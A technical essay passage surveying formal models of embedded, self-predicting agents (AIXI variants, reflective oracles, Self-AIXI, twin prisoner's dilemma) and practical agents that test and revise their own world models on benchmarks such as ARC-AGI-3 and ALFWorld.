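Each sum averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each maximum picks the best action in response. The actions to the right of the double bar are inputs, so AIXI assigns them no probabilities. It assumes that it will later do whatever is best. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it assumes that nothing in the environment can affect its policy.

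AIXI is also too complex to be part of any environment in its class. No program can learn to predict the output of every other program, because one of them could run the predictor and always print the digit to which it assigned the lower probability. A predictor that learns every computable environment therefore can't be computable itself. The mixture ξ still belongs to Hutter's slightly wider class, which includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. But AIXI does not, because it has to compare actions. If the approximations so far show that one action is worth at least 0.60 and another at least 0.58, the second may still turn out to be worth more, and no program can tell in general whether it will.

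This does no harm as long as AIXI is the only agent of its kind, because the rest of its world may still be in the class. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the opposite extreme in 2012. In their most radical model of "space-time embedded intelligence", the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The model leaves open whether those bits represent anything.

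### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI's limitation starts to matter when two learning agents meet. Suppose two parcel robots each choose corridor A or corridor B every morning, and both lose time if they choose the same one. Each assumes that the other picks A with some fixed probability, which it estimates from the other's past choices. It then takes the corridor that the other seems less likely to use, or A if the two seem equally likely. On the first morning both take A. On the second, each has seen the other take A, so both take B. Each has now seen the other take A and B once, so both take A again, and they continue to choose the same corridor every morning. Each robot's estimate approaches one half, as if the other were tossing a coin, although the other is simply alternating between A and B. Because each robot considers only fixed probabilities, its hypothesis class doesn't include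 a robot that learns.

A designer could add the learning robot to each class. But as Meulemans and colleagues explain, an agent with a larger class has different expectations, so it may behave in a way that the other agent's class leaves out. Adding that behaviour to the other agent's class may then change how the other agent behaves, and so on. The designer needs a class that is a fixed point, meaning it already contains the agents that plan with it. Finding a large class with this property is the grain-of-truth problem.

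Solving it would be valuable. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players of repeated games who see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. They showed that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. For the robots, one such equilibrium is that one always takes A and the other always takes B.

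### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Ordinary oracles don't solve the grain-of-truth problem, because an ordinary oracle can't answer some questions about machines that use it. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine will output 1 on a given input with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

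A reflective oracle could not exist without randomness. Meulemans and colleagues describe a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the machine would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the machine would always output 1. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes half the time, which makes the machine's probability of outputting 1 exactly one half. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the machine output 1 with probability 0.3.

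Unlike Dawid's contrarian, this machine can't make a randomized answer wrong. It reacts to each answer, but the question was about its overall probability, and either answer is allowed when that probability is exactly at the threshold.

An agent can use the oracle to compare the values of two actions, which no program can do for AIXI. Suppose the actions are worth u and v, both between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u − v)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The answer is yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. The agent is therefore a machine with access to the oracle, so it can appear in environments made of such machines. Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are these environments, so its hypotheses include worlds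 containing other reflective AIXIs.

The oracle's one arbitrary feature is how it treats machines that may run forever without producing any output. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues regard this as a conceptual drawback, though it doesn't affect predictions about machines that always finish.

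In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that such an oracle can be limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses at each of its values that eventually converges on the right one, although there may never be a way to tell how close a guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves this for machines that output symbols from any finite alphabet. Its search builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, the oracle's probabilities of giving particular answers are multiples of 1/2^k, and later refinements of the same partial oracle change each one by less than 1/2^k in total. For example, a probability of 0.625 at the third stage can end up only between 0.5 and 0.75.

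Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself, and think it suggests a way to approximate such an agent. But they note that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

Reflective AIXI can represent a fallible model of itself, but only one held by another agent. One of its hypotheses may be that the world contains another agent that is still learning and expects Reflective AIXI to turn left when it will turn right. It has no corresponding hypothesis about its own beliefs. Like AIXI, it treats its own actions as inputs.

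### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give an agent credences about its own behaviour. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ of environments, like AIXI, and also a mixture ζ of policies. It updates ζ by Bayes' law as it observes its own actions, just as it updates ξ from percepts. To choose an action after a history h, it calculates

πₛ(h) = argmax over a of Q(h, a),

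where Q(h, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and from then on behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI searches through all its possible future choices, but Self-AIXI optimizes only the next one and uses its self-prediction for the rest.

A single step of improvement may seem too little, but the steps can add up. When Self-AIXI picks an action that is better than ζ predicted, that action becomes part of the record, and ζ learns to expect choices of that kind. The next improvement starts from this better prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected gap between the value of Self-AIXI's policy and that of the best policy tends to zero, where both values are calculated with ξ. Roughly, once ζ predicts the agent accurately, no single change of action can gain much, and an agent in that position must be close to optimal. If the expected gain from the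 best single change is below β, the expected gap is below

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the weight that each step's reward has relative to the step before, and α comes from one of the conditions. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the gap is at most about 18 times β.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" uses convergence in expectation because AIXI itself doesn't meet stronger standards of optimality, and it reports that any agent that meets them is certain to die eventually. In tests of practical approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI approximation did better than the AIXI one in three environments and equally well in the other two.

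The theorem applies only if Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that ζ covers. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, since adding the policy to the class changes ζ, which may change the policy. Catt and colleagues left this problem open. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues later showed that reflective oracles solve it, as did Meulemans and colleagues.

The other condition has turned out to be a more serious problem. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 4 at the entrance to a hall, or go in and choose between two turnings, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing. If it predicts only a 0.3 probability that it would take the good turning, it values going in at 3 and takes the 4. Once inside, it would compare 10 with nothing and choose correctly, and a few visits would correct its self-prediction, but it never goes in. It might infer from its choices elsewhere that it usually takes the better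 option, but whether it makes that inference depends on its prior.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the agent to be "sensible off-policy". The gap between the best it could do and what it predicts it will do must not be much larger after an untried action than after the actions it normally takes. In the hall, this gap is 7 if the robot goes in and zero if it takes the 4. They conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this, showing that an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead can fail to approach the best policy, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth. The failure occurs in a computable environment, with a standard simplicity prior based on a suitably chosen programming language. They credit Wyeth with independently identifying the same failure, without a rigorous proof. An agent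 that looks further ahead as time passes avoids the problem.

The robot in the hall example underestimates how well it would choose, and this mistake keeps it from the evidence that would correct it. It has credences about its own policy but uses them only to predict its actions. To plan around its mistake, it would need to represent that its prediction of 0.3 might be wrong. Visiting the hall would then have value as a test of that prediction.

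### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent. Their joint AIXI has a single mixture over whole histories of alternating actions and percepts, and treats both as products of the same unknown process. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted that action, which can change what it expects to happen next.

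The difficulty shows up even in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI learns this easily. If it gives this environment a prior weight of 1/1,000, the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below 1/1,000, whatever actions it takes. By contrast, each of Joint AIXI's hypotheses has to predict the actions as well as the rewards, so one that predicts the rewards correctly may still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

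Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the correct rewards together tends to zero. Their proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about digit sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before. For some of these sequences, the probability that a universal predictor assigns to the repeated digit does not converge to one.

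No program can print such a sequence of actions. If one could, another program could print the whole history of actions and rewards, and the predictor would learn it. The proof therefore needs an adversary to pick the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what it will do. Joint AIXI's real actions may never follow such a sequence, and nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

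Dividing the predictor's probabilities for the possible next percepts by their sum removes the failure. The sum may be less than 1 because some of joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. For example, suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.399 to the history ending. After division, the correct reward has a probability of 0.6 / 0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change the prediction of the next percept approaches certainty in any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The original predictor therefore failed on the adversary's sequence because it kept giving substantial probability to the history ending. It gave hardly any to the wrong reward. Whether the result extends to environments that involve chance is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

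Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but its hypothesis class doesn't include its actual policy. Every hypothesis it has about itself is therefore wrong, and it can't assign any credence to the possibility that they all are.

### Universes that include the agent

Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, combines a single mixture like joint AIXI's with a hypothesis class that contains the agent. Each hypothesis is a universe λ that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The mixture of universes, ρ, supplies a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a). If ρ gives the true universe positive weight, both models become accurate in the long run.

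Meulemans and colleagues build suitable classes either with reflective oracles or with a new oracle that answers questions about ρ itself, such as whether ρ assigns a probability above p to the next digit being 1. They prove that this new oracle exists, and it leaves out machines that never finish instead of assigning their missing probability arbitrarily. However, all agents that use it must share one prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore only approximate ideal planning, though the approximation can improve over time.

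In this framework, an agent's beliefs about itself and about the rest of the world can be coupled, meaning that evidence about one is evidence about the other. Every universe consists of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν. The strength of the coupling for a universe λ is

S(λ) = log₂[ w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν)) ],

where w is the prior weight. Suppose π takes 100 bits to describe, and so does ν, because ν contains another agent that runs π. A program that describes both can reuse the same code, so it may take only 110 bits. The universe then has a weight of about 2^(−110), compared with 2^(−200) if the weights of π and ν were independent, so S is 90 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior of this kind is always coupled, and that S can be as large as one likes. An agent with such a prior will therefore tend to predict similar agents from its own behaviour.

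### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Coupled beliefs can change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, a player gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

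In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, the agents have to discover that they are copies. Each gives some credence c to playing against a copy and the rest to playing against an independent opponent. They play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. If an independent opponent cooperates with probability p, the expected payoffs are

- for cooperating: 2c + 2(1 − c)p
- for defecting: c + (1 − c)(1 + 2p).

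The difference is 2c − 1, so an agent cooperates when c is above one half. Suppose c starts at 0.3, and an independent opponent would defect with probability 0.5 in each of the first two rounds. The agents then behave as follows:

| Round | Credence that the other is a copy | Advantage of cooperating | Choice of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.40 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.08 | Defect |
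| 3 | 0.63 | 0.26 | Cooperate |

Each time their actions match, the agents become more confident that they are copies, and after the third round they go on cooperating. The outcome depends on the prior. If the agents initially assign probability one half to an independent opponent defecting forever against a defector, they never cooperate unless c starts above one third.

Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, on which the best action is the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists would object that an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so the link between the two is no reason to cooperate. They would defect even against a known copy. The agent that may refuse free information in Newcomb's problem also reasons evidentially, which gives some grounds for caution about the approach. Meulemans and colleagues choose it because it makes cooperation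 possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily separate causes from other evidence.

The example also doesn't show that an agent has to model itself to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that has hypotheses only about its environment, one of which is that the environment copies the agent's actions. With the same starting credence in this hypothesis, this agent has the same threshold for eventually cooperating as one that models itself. It falsely believes that its action causes the other player's, but this mistake never reduces its reward in this game. An observer who saw only the moves might not be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

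### Embedded equilibria

A "subjective embedded equilibrium" is a set of policies and beliefs in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own model, and each model correctly predicts what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games with visible moves, their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. Besides a grain of truth, the proof requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent never gives a possible history a probability of zero. Without this uncertainty, the agent could face the same division by zero as in the five-and-ten problem, because it would have no prediction for actions it was sure it wouldn't take.

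In the long run, an agent may still become certain that it will cooperate. Defecting then has probability 0, so the agent's prediction of what would happen if it defected has to come from a limit. Suppose it gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. Given that it defects, the probability that the other player also defects is ε/ε = 1, however small ε becomes, so cooperation is the best choice. If it instead gives the ε to defecting while the other player cooperates, it expects a payoff of 3 from defecting, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. An agent with either assignment correctly expects mutual cooperation with a probability that approaches 1, and nothing it observes will show which prediction about defecting is right.

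Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter "embedded equilibrium" to settle such questions. The agents share knowledge of each other's policies, the possible universes and their probabilities, and they use these probabilities to work out what an untried action would imply. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. In repeated games, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium if they all have the same mixture ρ. This strong assumption still takes the probabilities of the alternative universes as given.

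When agents must also learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, so it never departs from it and never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore as well as learn well. Planning for the value of information helps, but it often isn't enough to make an agent test a belief in catastrophe.

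### Which of these agents would lock the gate

Uncertainty about one's own actions sounds like self-doubt, and we can use the robot at the bridge to test whether it works the same way. The robot's map may revert overnight, which would lead it to cross the closed bridge unless it locks the gate tonight. Suppose the crossing counts as the robot's own action, and that any agent with credences about its own actions has learned to expect this mistake half the time.

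| Agent | Predicts its own actions? | Can its own policy be in its hypothesis class? | Locks the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | No |
| Reflective AIXI | No | Only as the policy of another agent | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | No | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | Yes, with a reflective oracle | Yes |
| Embedded agent with full planning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedded agent with one-step planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

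Surprisingly, the embedded agent with full planning leaves the gate unlocked, even though it predicts that it may cross the closed bridge. Meulemans and colleagues note that its planner replaces the self-model with whatever policy would be best. The best policy doesn't cross a closed bridge, so the planner gives locking the gate no benefit. The one-step planner assumes that it will behave tomorrow as its self-model predicts. It therefore expects to lose more by leaving the gate open than by locking it, so it locks the gate. It does better than the full planner because the full planner assumes that it will be able to carry out its plan.

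Locking the gate requires only a behavioural self-model. Some hypotheses in the framework of Meulemans and colleagues go further by describing universes in which the agent consults ρ, the predictor it is using now. Suppose ρ gives a probability of 0.4 to the bridge being open, while one of these universes gives it 0.9. That universe includes the agent's credence of 0.4 alongside its own 0.9, so it represents the agent as underestimating the chance. On a lenient reading, this is a fallible self-model, and a more detailed one than the parcel robot's. A stricter reading also requires something in the agent to treat the 0.4 as a belief about the bridge. The planning rule does not treat it that way, because it uses the universe only to predict actions and percepts.

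Even on the lenient reading, the self-doubt is limited. The 0.4 is an average over all the universes in the class, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and the agent has no reason to change it. Like Dawid's forecaster, the agent is also certain from the start that its predictions, including those about itself, will eventually become accurate. If the rest of the world is too complex for any machine with access to the oracle to model, its predictions may never become accurate, but the agent will be just as certain that they will.

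## Agents built to look for errors in their own models

An idealized agent that is certain its predictions will become accurate has no reason to look for mistakes in them, but people who build working agents do, because planning tends to find a model's mistakes and act on them. A planner compares many possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. That prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is that the chosen plan ranked first because of an error.

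Suppose the parcel robot knows from long experience that its usual route takes 9 minutes. It also has estimates for routes it has never tried, all of which really take 10 minutes. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 minute. With one untried route, the chance that its estimate falls below 9 minutes and the robot wrongly prefers it is 16%. With 10 untried routes, the chance of such a mistake is 82%. With 100, it is practically certain, and the lowest estimate will typically be about 7.5 minutes.

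The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It affects planners that treat their model's best guess as the truth. An agent with good credences can avoid it. If the robot knew that untried routes nearly always take about 10 minutes, it would attribute an estimate of 7.5 minutes to error.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much an agent's errors can worsen its choice at a single step. The agent imagines the outcomes of a few candidate actions and scores each from 0 to 100, where lower is better. If no score is off by more than ε, these errors can make the choice worse by at most 2ε. With ε = 10, an action with a true score of 30 may be scored 40 while one with a true score of 49 is scored 39, so the agent may choose the second, which is worse by 19. The agent doesn't know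 the true scores, so it can't work out its own ε.

### Rewarding the discovery of errors

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to make an agent seek out its model's errors. One neural network learns to predict what will follow each action. A second network chooses the actions and gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it learns to choose actions whose results the first can't yet predict. As the first network's predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on, a pattern Schmidhuber described as curiosity and boredom.

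Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails when something is unpredictable by nature. An agent in front of a screen of random static would keep collecting rewards forever. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the reduction in error instead. An agent whose average error about a door falls from 0.5 to 0.3 then gets a reward of 0.2, but it gets no reward for watching the static if its average error there stays at 0.5.

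An agent rewarded in this way has to visit a place before it finds out how wrong its model is there. Exploration by disagreement gives it an estimate in advance. The designer trains several models on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree about corridors the robot has often used and differ about corridors it has never seen. The planner sends the robot where the predictions differ, and the models train on what it finds. Static soon stops attracting the robot, because all the models learn to predict the same average. Models trained alike can also share a mistake, which this method would not detect.

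Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, return to actual errors, at a much larger scale. Their world model has 1.3 billion parameters and generates video of the game Minecraft. It first learns from recordings of people searching for caves, and then goes through a repeated cycle:

1. An adversary plays the real game. It starts as a copy of a program trained to imitate human players.
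2. The world model receives the opening frames and the adversary's actions, and predicts the rest of the video.
3. The adversary earns a reward for the gap between the predicted video and the real one, minus a penalty for playing unlike the original imitator.
4. A store keeps the sessions with large errors, and gives lower priority to those that the model has since learned to predict.
5. The world model trains on an equal mixture of these sessions and the original recordings.

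The baseline got the same amount of extra training, but on sessions played by the unchanged imitator. Güzel and colleagues compared the models on 300 clips from three tasks that were not in the training data. The error in predicted motion was 28.2 before the extra training, 25.6 for the baseline and 24.6 for PROWL. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from more training. The adversary reduced the remaining error by about 4% overall and by 7% on the hardest tenth of the clips. In longer predictions of about ten seconds, the baseline was barely better than the original model on visual similarity, while a version of PROWL with a stronger penalty reduced the error by nearly 7%. Güzel and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

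When the penalty was weak, the adversary learned to swing the camera about. This produced large prediction errors, but training on them did little to improve the model elsewhere. The problem resembles the screen of static, except that the model could have learned to predict the swinging camera, though it wasn't worth learning. Güzel and colleagues conclude that prediction error alone is not a good enough signal.

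The adversary learns roughly where the world model goes wrong, but it doesn't represent what the model predicts there or why. It is also a separate program from any agent that might later plan with the model. The finished world model generates video without marking the parts that are likely to be wrong, so only the designers treat it as fallible. A planner that chooses actions using disagreement among its models does more of this itself, since it can estimate before acting that they may be wrong about an unfamiliar corridor.

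### Assuming the model is wrong where data are thin

An agent can't always collect new data. Suppose the parcel robot has to plan from a log of past trips and can't make new ones until the plan is final. It can still train several models on the log and measure how much they disagree, but now it should avoid routes where they disagree. If the models' estimates for the 7.5-minute route typically differ by a minute, and the robot adds twice that amount as a penalty, the route counts as 9.5 minutes and the robot keeps to its usual one. A pessimistic agent can thus penalize the same uncertainty that a curious agent rewards.

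Two systems from 2020 work broadly in this way. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a low reward if the agent enters a region where the models' predictions differ too much. Both systems train the agent in a simulation that is deliberately more pessimistic than the models' best guess.

RAMBO, a 2022 system by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, builds the pessimism into the model itself. It first fits a model to the recorded data, then alternates between training the policy inside the model to get more reward and retraining the model to lower that policy's reward. The model must still fit the recorded data, so it changes mainly where there are few records. Its role is much like that of the imaginary opponent in robust choice.

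This protects the agent from routes that only look fast, but a pessimistic robot may never find out that an untried corridor really takes only 5 minutes. This approach also makes little use of self-knowledge. A policy trained by RAMBO is cautious in unfamiliar places, but it needn't contain any estimate of how reliable its model was, because its designers already allowed for errors during training.

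### Memento 3 and the replay check

A third approach is to test a model against everything that has happened so far and rewrite it when it fails. Sergey Rodionov built an agent that does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose controls, rules and goals the player has to work out. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes how a language model writes a world model as a Python program, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it.

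Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, started from Rodionov's code and added a rulebook, in which the language model writes down in ordinary English what it takes the rules of the game to be. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It acts and records what it sees.
2. If a prediction fails, it decides whether the rule was wrong or the program failed to carry out a correct rule.
3. It revises the rulebook if necessary, and then the program.
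4. It replays every recorded action in the new program. The program must reproduce all 64 × 64 cells of every recorded frame, and the language model must judge that it matches the rulebook.
5. If the program passes, the agent searches it for a route to the goal and carries out the plan one action at a time, stopping at the first wrong prediction.

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needed when first playing the game. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level earns a quarter of the full credit for that level. Memento 3, using Claude Opus 5, finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored the maximum of 100. It took 7,518 actions, compared with 17,135 for people. Rodionov's agent came second, with a score of 99.0 and 8,347 actions, followed by systems that scored 85.1 and 78.4. These systems didn't all use the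 same language model, so the differences don't measure the effect of their designs alone.

A model can pass the check and still be wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, every wall seen so far has been in column 7. The rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well, but predict different things once a wall appears elsewhere. Replay removes rules that conflict with the record and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

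The planner ignores this remaining doubt because it assigns the chosen program a probability of 1. Zhao and colleagues point out that a wrong model can then last indefinitely if the plans it produces never lead to a situation where it visibly fails. Vovk's decision maker, who never learned what would happen if he chose 1, had the same problem.

One remedy is to keep several models that all fit the record and pick one at random for each stretch of planning. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two models on the game that takes people the most actions. The agent needed 597 actions with two models, compared with 899 with one. This was only one comparison on one game, but the result is what one would expect if different wrong models lead the agent to different evidence.

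The rulebook is the clearest example in any of these systems of an agent representing its own model as possibly wrong. In one run, before the first move, it listed two competing hypotheses about how the game's symbols were oriented. It went through eleven versions in that run, and a later one reversed an earlier rule. The agent can also look up its old rulebooks and programs, so it can represent its past models as mistaken. When it finds no plan that reaches the goal, it may choose an action to settle an open question in the rulebook. Its doubts therefore affect what it explores and how it revises its model, even though it treats the current program as certain when making each plan.

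Exact replay also isn't always possible. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent learn the video game Pong, its program never reproduced every detail of the picture, so they judged the agent by how well it played. It won three games 21–0 after 9,504 frames of learning, compared with 400,000 for two efficient learning systems. An agent can evidently do very well with a model it has already found to be wrong in some details.

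### What removing the check costs

Zhao and colleagues tested removing the rulebook, but not removing the replay check. In three games, the agent still finished every level without the rulebook, but took 677 actions instead of 617. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, comes closer to testing the check. Two versions of Rodionov's agent had to write a world model as a program and simplify it regularly, but only one also had to make the program reproduce the record exactly. Each version played the 25 public games once with each language model and level of reasoning effort.

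| Language model and effort | Score without replay check | Score with replay check | Extra computing cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 30.6 | 39.2 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 53.1 | 53.7 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.4 | 65.6 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73.1 | 74.8 | 36% |

The version without the check scored 0.6 to 8.6 points lower. Some of that gap may be due to other differences, because the version with the check also had templates, a fixed program structure and tools for finding mismatches.

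With a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, an agent without the replay check finished every level and scored 96.0. This agent only had to keep a written description of the game, but it could still write and run small programs, so it may have done some checking of its own. The agent with the replay check scored 98.8 and used more than three times as much computing. Both results come from public games that may have been in the language model's training data.

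The check also didn't stop the agent from getting stuck on a wrong idea, which Rodionov calls tunnel vision. In one game, the version with the check scored 4.8 using GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, while the version that kept only a written description scored 90.6. After repeated failures, a later version of the agent receives a prompt to consider what its world model may be missing. That version scored 82.0, up from 74.8, though Rodionov had also made the game program faster.

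Rodionov's design also keeps a small, explicit record of what the agent can't explain. When the agent can't account for a visual detail, it may patch the predicted picture by hand, but the checking program then reports a warning. The prompt describes such patches as a debt, a sign that the model is still missing some rule or hidden object.

### A slow model that corrects a fast one

In *Think Once, Act Fast* (November 2026), Lai, Li and Liu describe JevRSI, a design that divides the work between two models. A small, fast model chooses each action from a list. A large language model works in the background, writing advice for the small model, a memory of where it has been, and a program that serves as a world model. Before each choice, this program predicts the effects of the possible actions. In a crafting game, for example, it might predict that making one unit of C will use up two of A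 and one of B.

After each action, the system compares the prediction with the result. If they conflict, it waits until the episode ends, then gives the language model up to eight of the errors and prompts it to write a better program. It tests the new program on about 150 past steps and all the steps of the current episode. A first program must make checkable predictions for at least half of the steps, and at least 60% of those predictions must be right. A revised program may be up to two percentage points less accurate than the old one on the same steps. These standards are much looser than Memento 3's. They allow the fast model to use a rough program early, but also to act on predictions that are often wrong.

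Lai and colleagues compared JevRSI with several alternatives on household tasks in unfamiliar rooms (ALFWorld), navigation on new maps (BabyAI) and crafting with longer recipes (TextCraft). All the systems in this table use the same fast model, the same language model, or both:

| System | ALFWorld | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 45.5% | 36.0% | 62.7% |
| Language model choosing every action | 82.8% | 72.7% | 62.0% |
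| Fast model with help written in advance and never revised | 59.7% | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| Language model takes over when the fast model's confidence is below 0.8 | 81.3% | 58.0% | 4.0% |
| JevRSI | 85.8% | 65.3% | 64.0% |

The never-revised system did worse than JevRSI on all three, which suggests that revision helps. But the two systems also differ in other ways, and on TextCraft the never-revised system did far worse than the fast model alone, so the lack of revision can't account for the whole gap. Lai and colleagues also tested JevRSI without its world model, using a different language model. Success on BabyAI fell from 64.0% to 37.3%, almost down to the fast model's own level. This shows that having a world model helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking that model.

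The fast model receives the predicted effects but not how often such predictions have been wrong. The surrounding software keeps that record, and the language model receives the errors along with a warning that a wrong prediction misleads the fast model. So the system as a whole represents its world model as fallible, but the part that chooses actions does not.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best problem solver, but it was worse than Qwen3.8-27B at correcting the fast model. It solved 99% of the BabyAI tasks when it chose every action itself. As the background model, it started only 10 rounds of revision, compared with 67 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the fast model succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 64% with Qwen3.8-27B. Lai and colleagues infer that recognizing when something needs revision is a different skill from reasoning well about a task.

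A model can reproduce the record more accurately without leading to better decisions, for instance if the agent has misunderstood the goal. Zhao and colleagues cite an ARC-AGI-3 system called Tycho, whose results show this.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent can also estimate whether it will succeed at a task, without locating any particular error. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) describes two agents that do this. The first controls a simulated robot arm. It extends Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model and practises inside it, by adding an output that predicts whether the agent will finish its task and roughly when. After training on ten tasks, the agent got 20 attempts at each of ten new ones. It solved seven, while Dreamer-v3 solved none.

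The new output predicted success or failure with 92% accuracy. The 39% accuracy given for Dreamer-v3 is a poor comparison, because Dreamer-v3 never succeeded, yet Valiente and Pilly counted the higher half of its value estimates as predictions of success.

The way the agent uses its forecasts is also risky. When it imagines the next few steps, it repeatedly adjusts its internal description of the situation to raise the predicted chance of success, then acts on the adjusted description. This exposes the agent to the optimizer's curse, because the search can favor descriptions that the predictor overrates. The adjustments were small and evidently helped on these tasks, but a longer search could produce a description that is optimistic rather than accurate.

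The second agent does household tasks in ALFWorld using a small language model. At each step it writes five possible continuations, estimates each one's chance of success with a separate network, and starts on the one with the highest estimate. It succeeded on 84% of 134 new tasks, compared with 45% for Reflexion, an agent that writes itself notes about its failures. But Valiente and Pilly had also trained the MUSE language model on successful episodes, so the difference can't be attributed to self-assessment alone.

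Before any practice on a new task, the network correctly predicted success or failure only 60% of the time. Since the agent succeeded in 84% of episodes, always predicting success would probably have been more accurate. After five practice episodes, the network's accuracy rose to 85%, and 93% of the time it scored part of a successful episode higher than part of a failed one. The agent apparently had to practice each task to learn how competent it was at it.

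An agent's forecast of its own success is a behavioural self-model. The forecast may be low because the agent's world model is wrong, because its arm is clumsy, or because the task is impossible. The agent can use a low forecast to decide to try something else, but not to identify which of its beliefs to correct.

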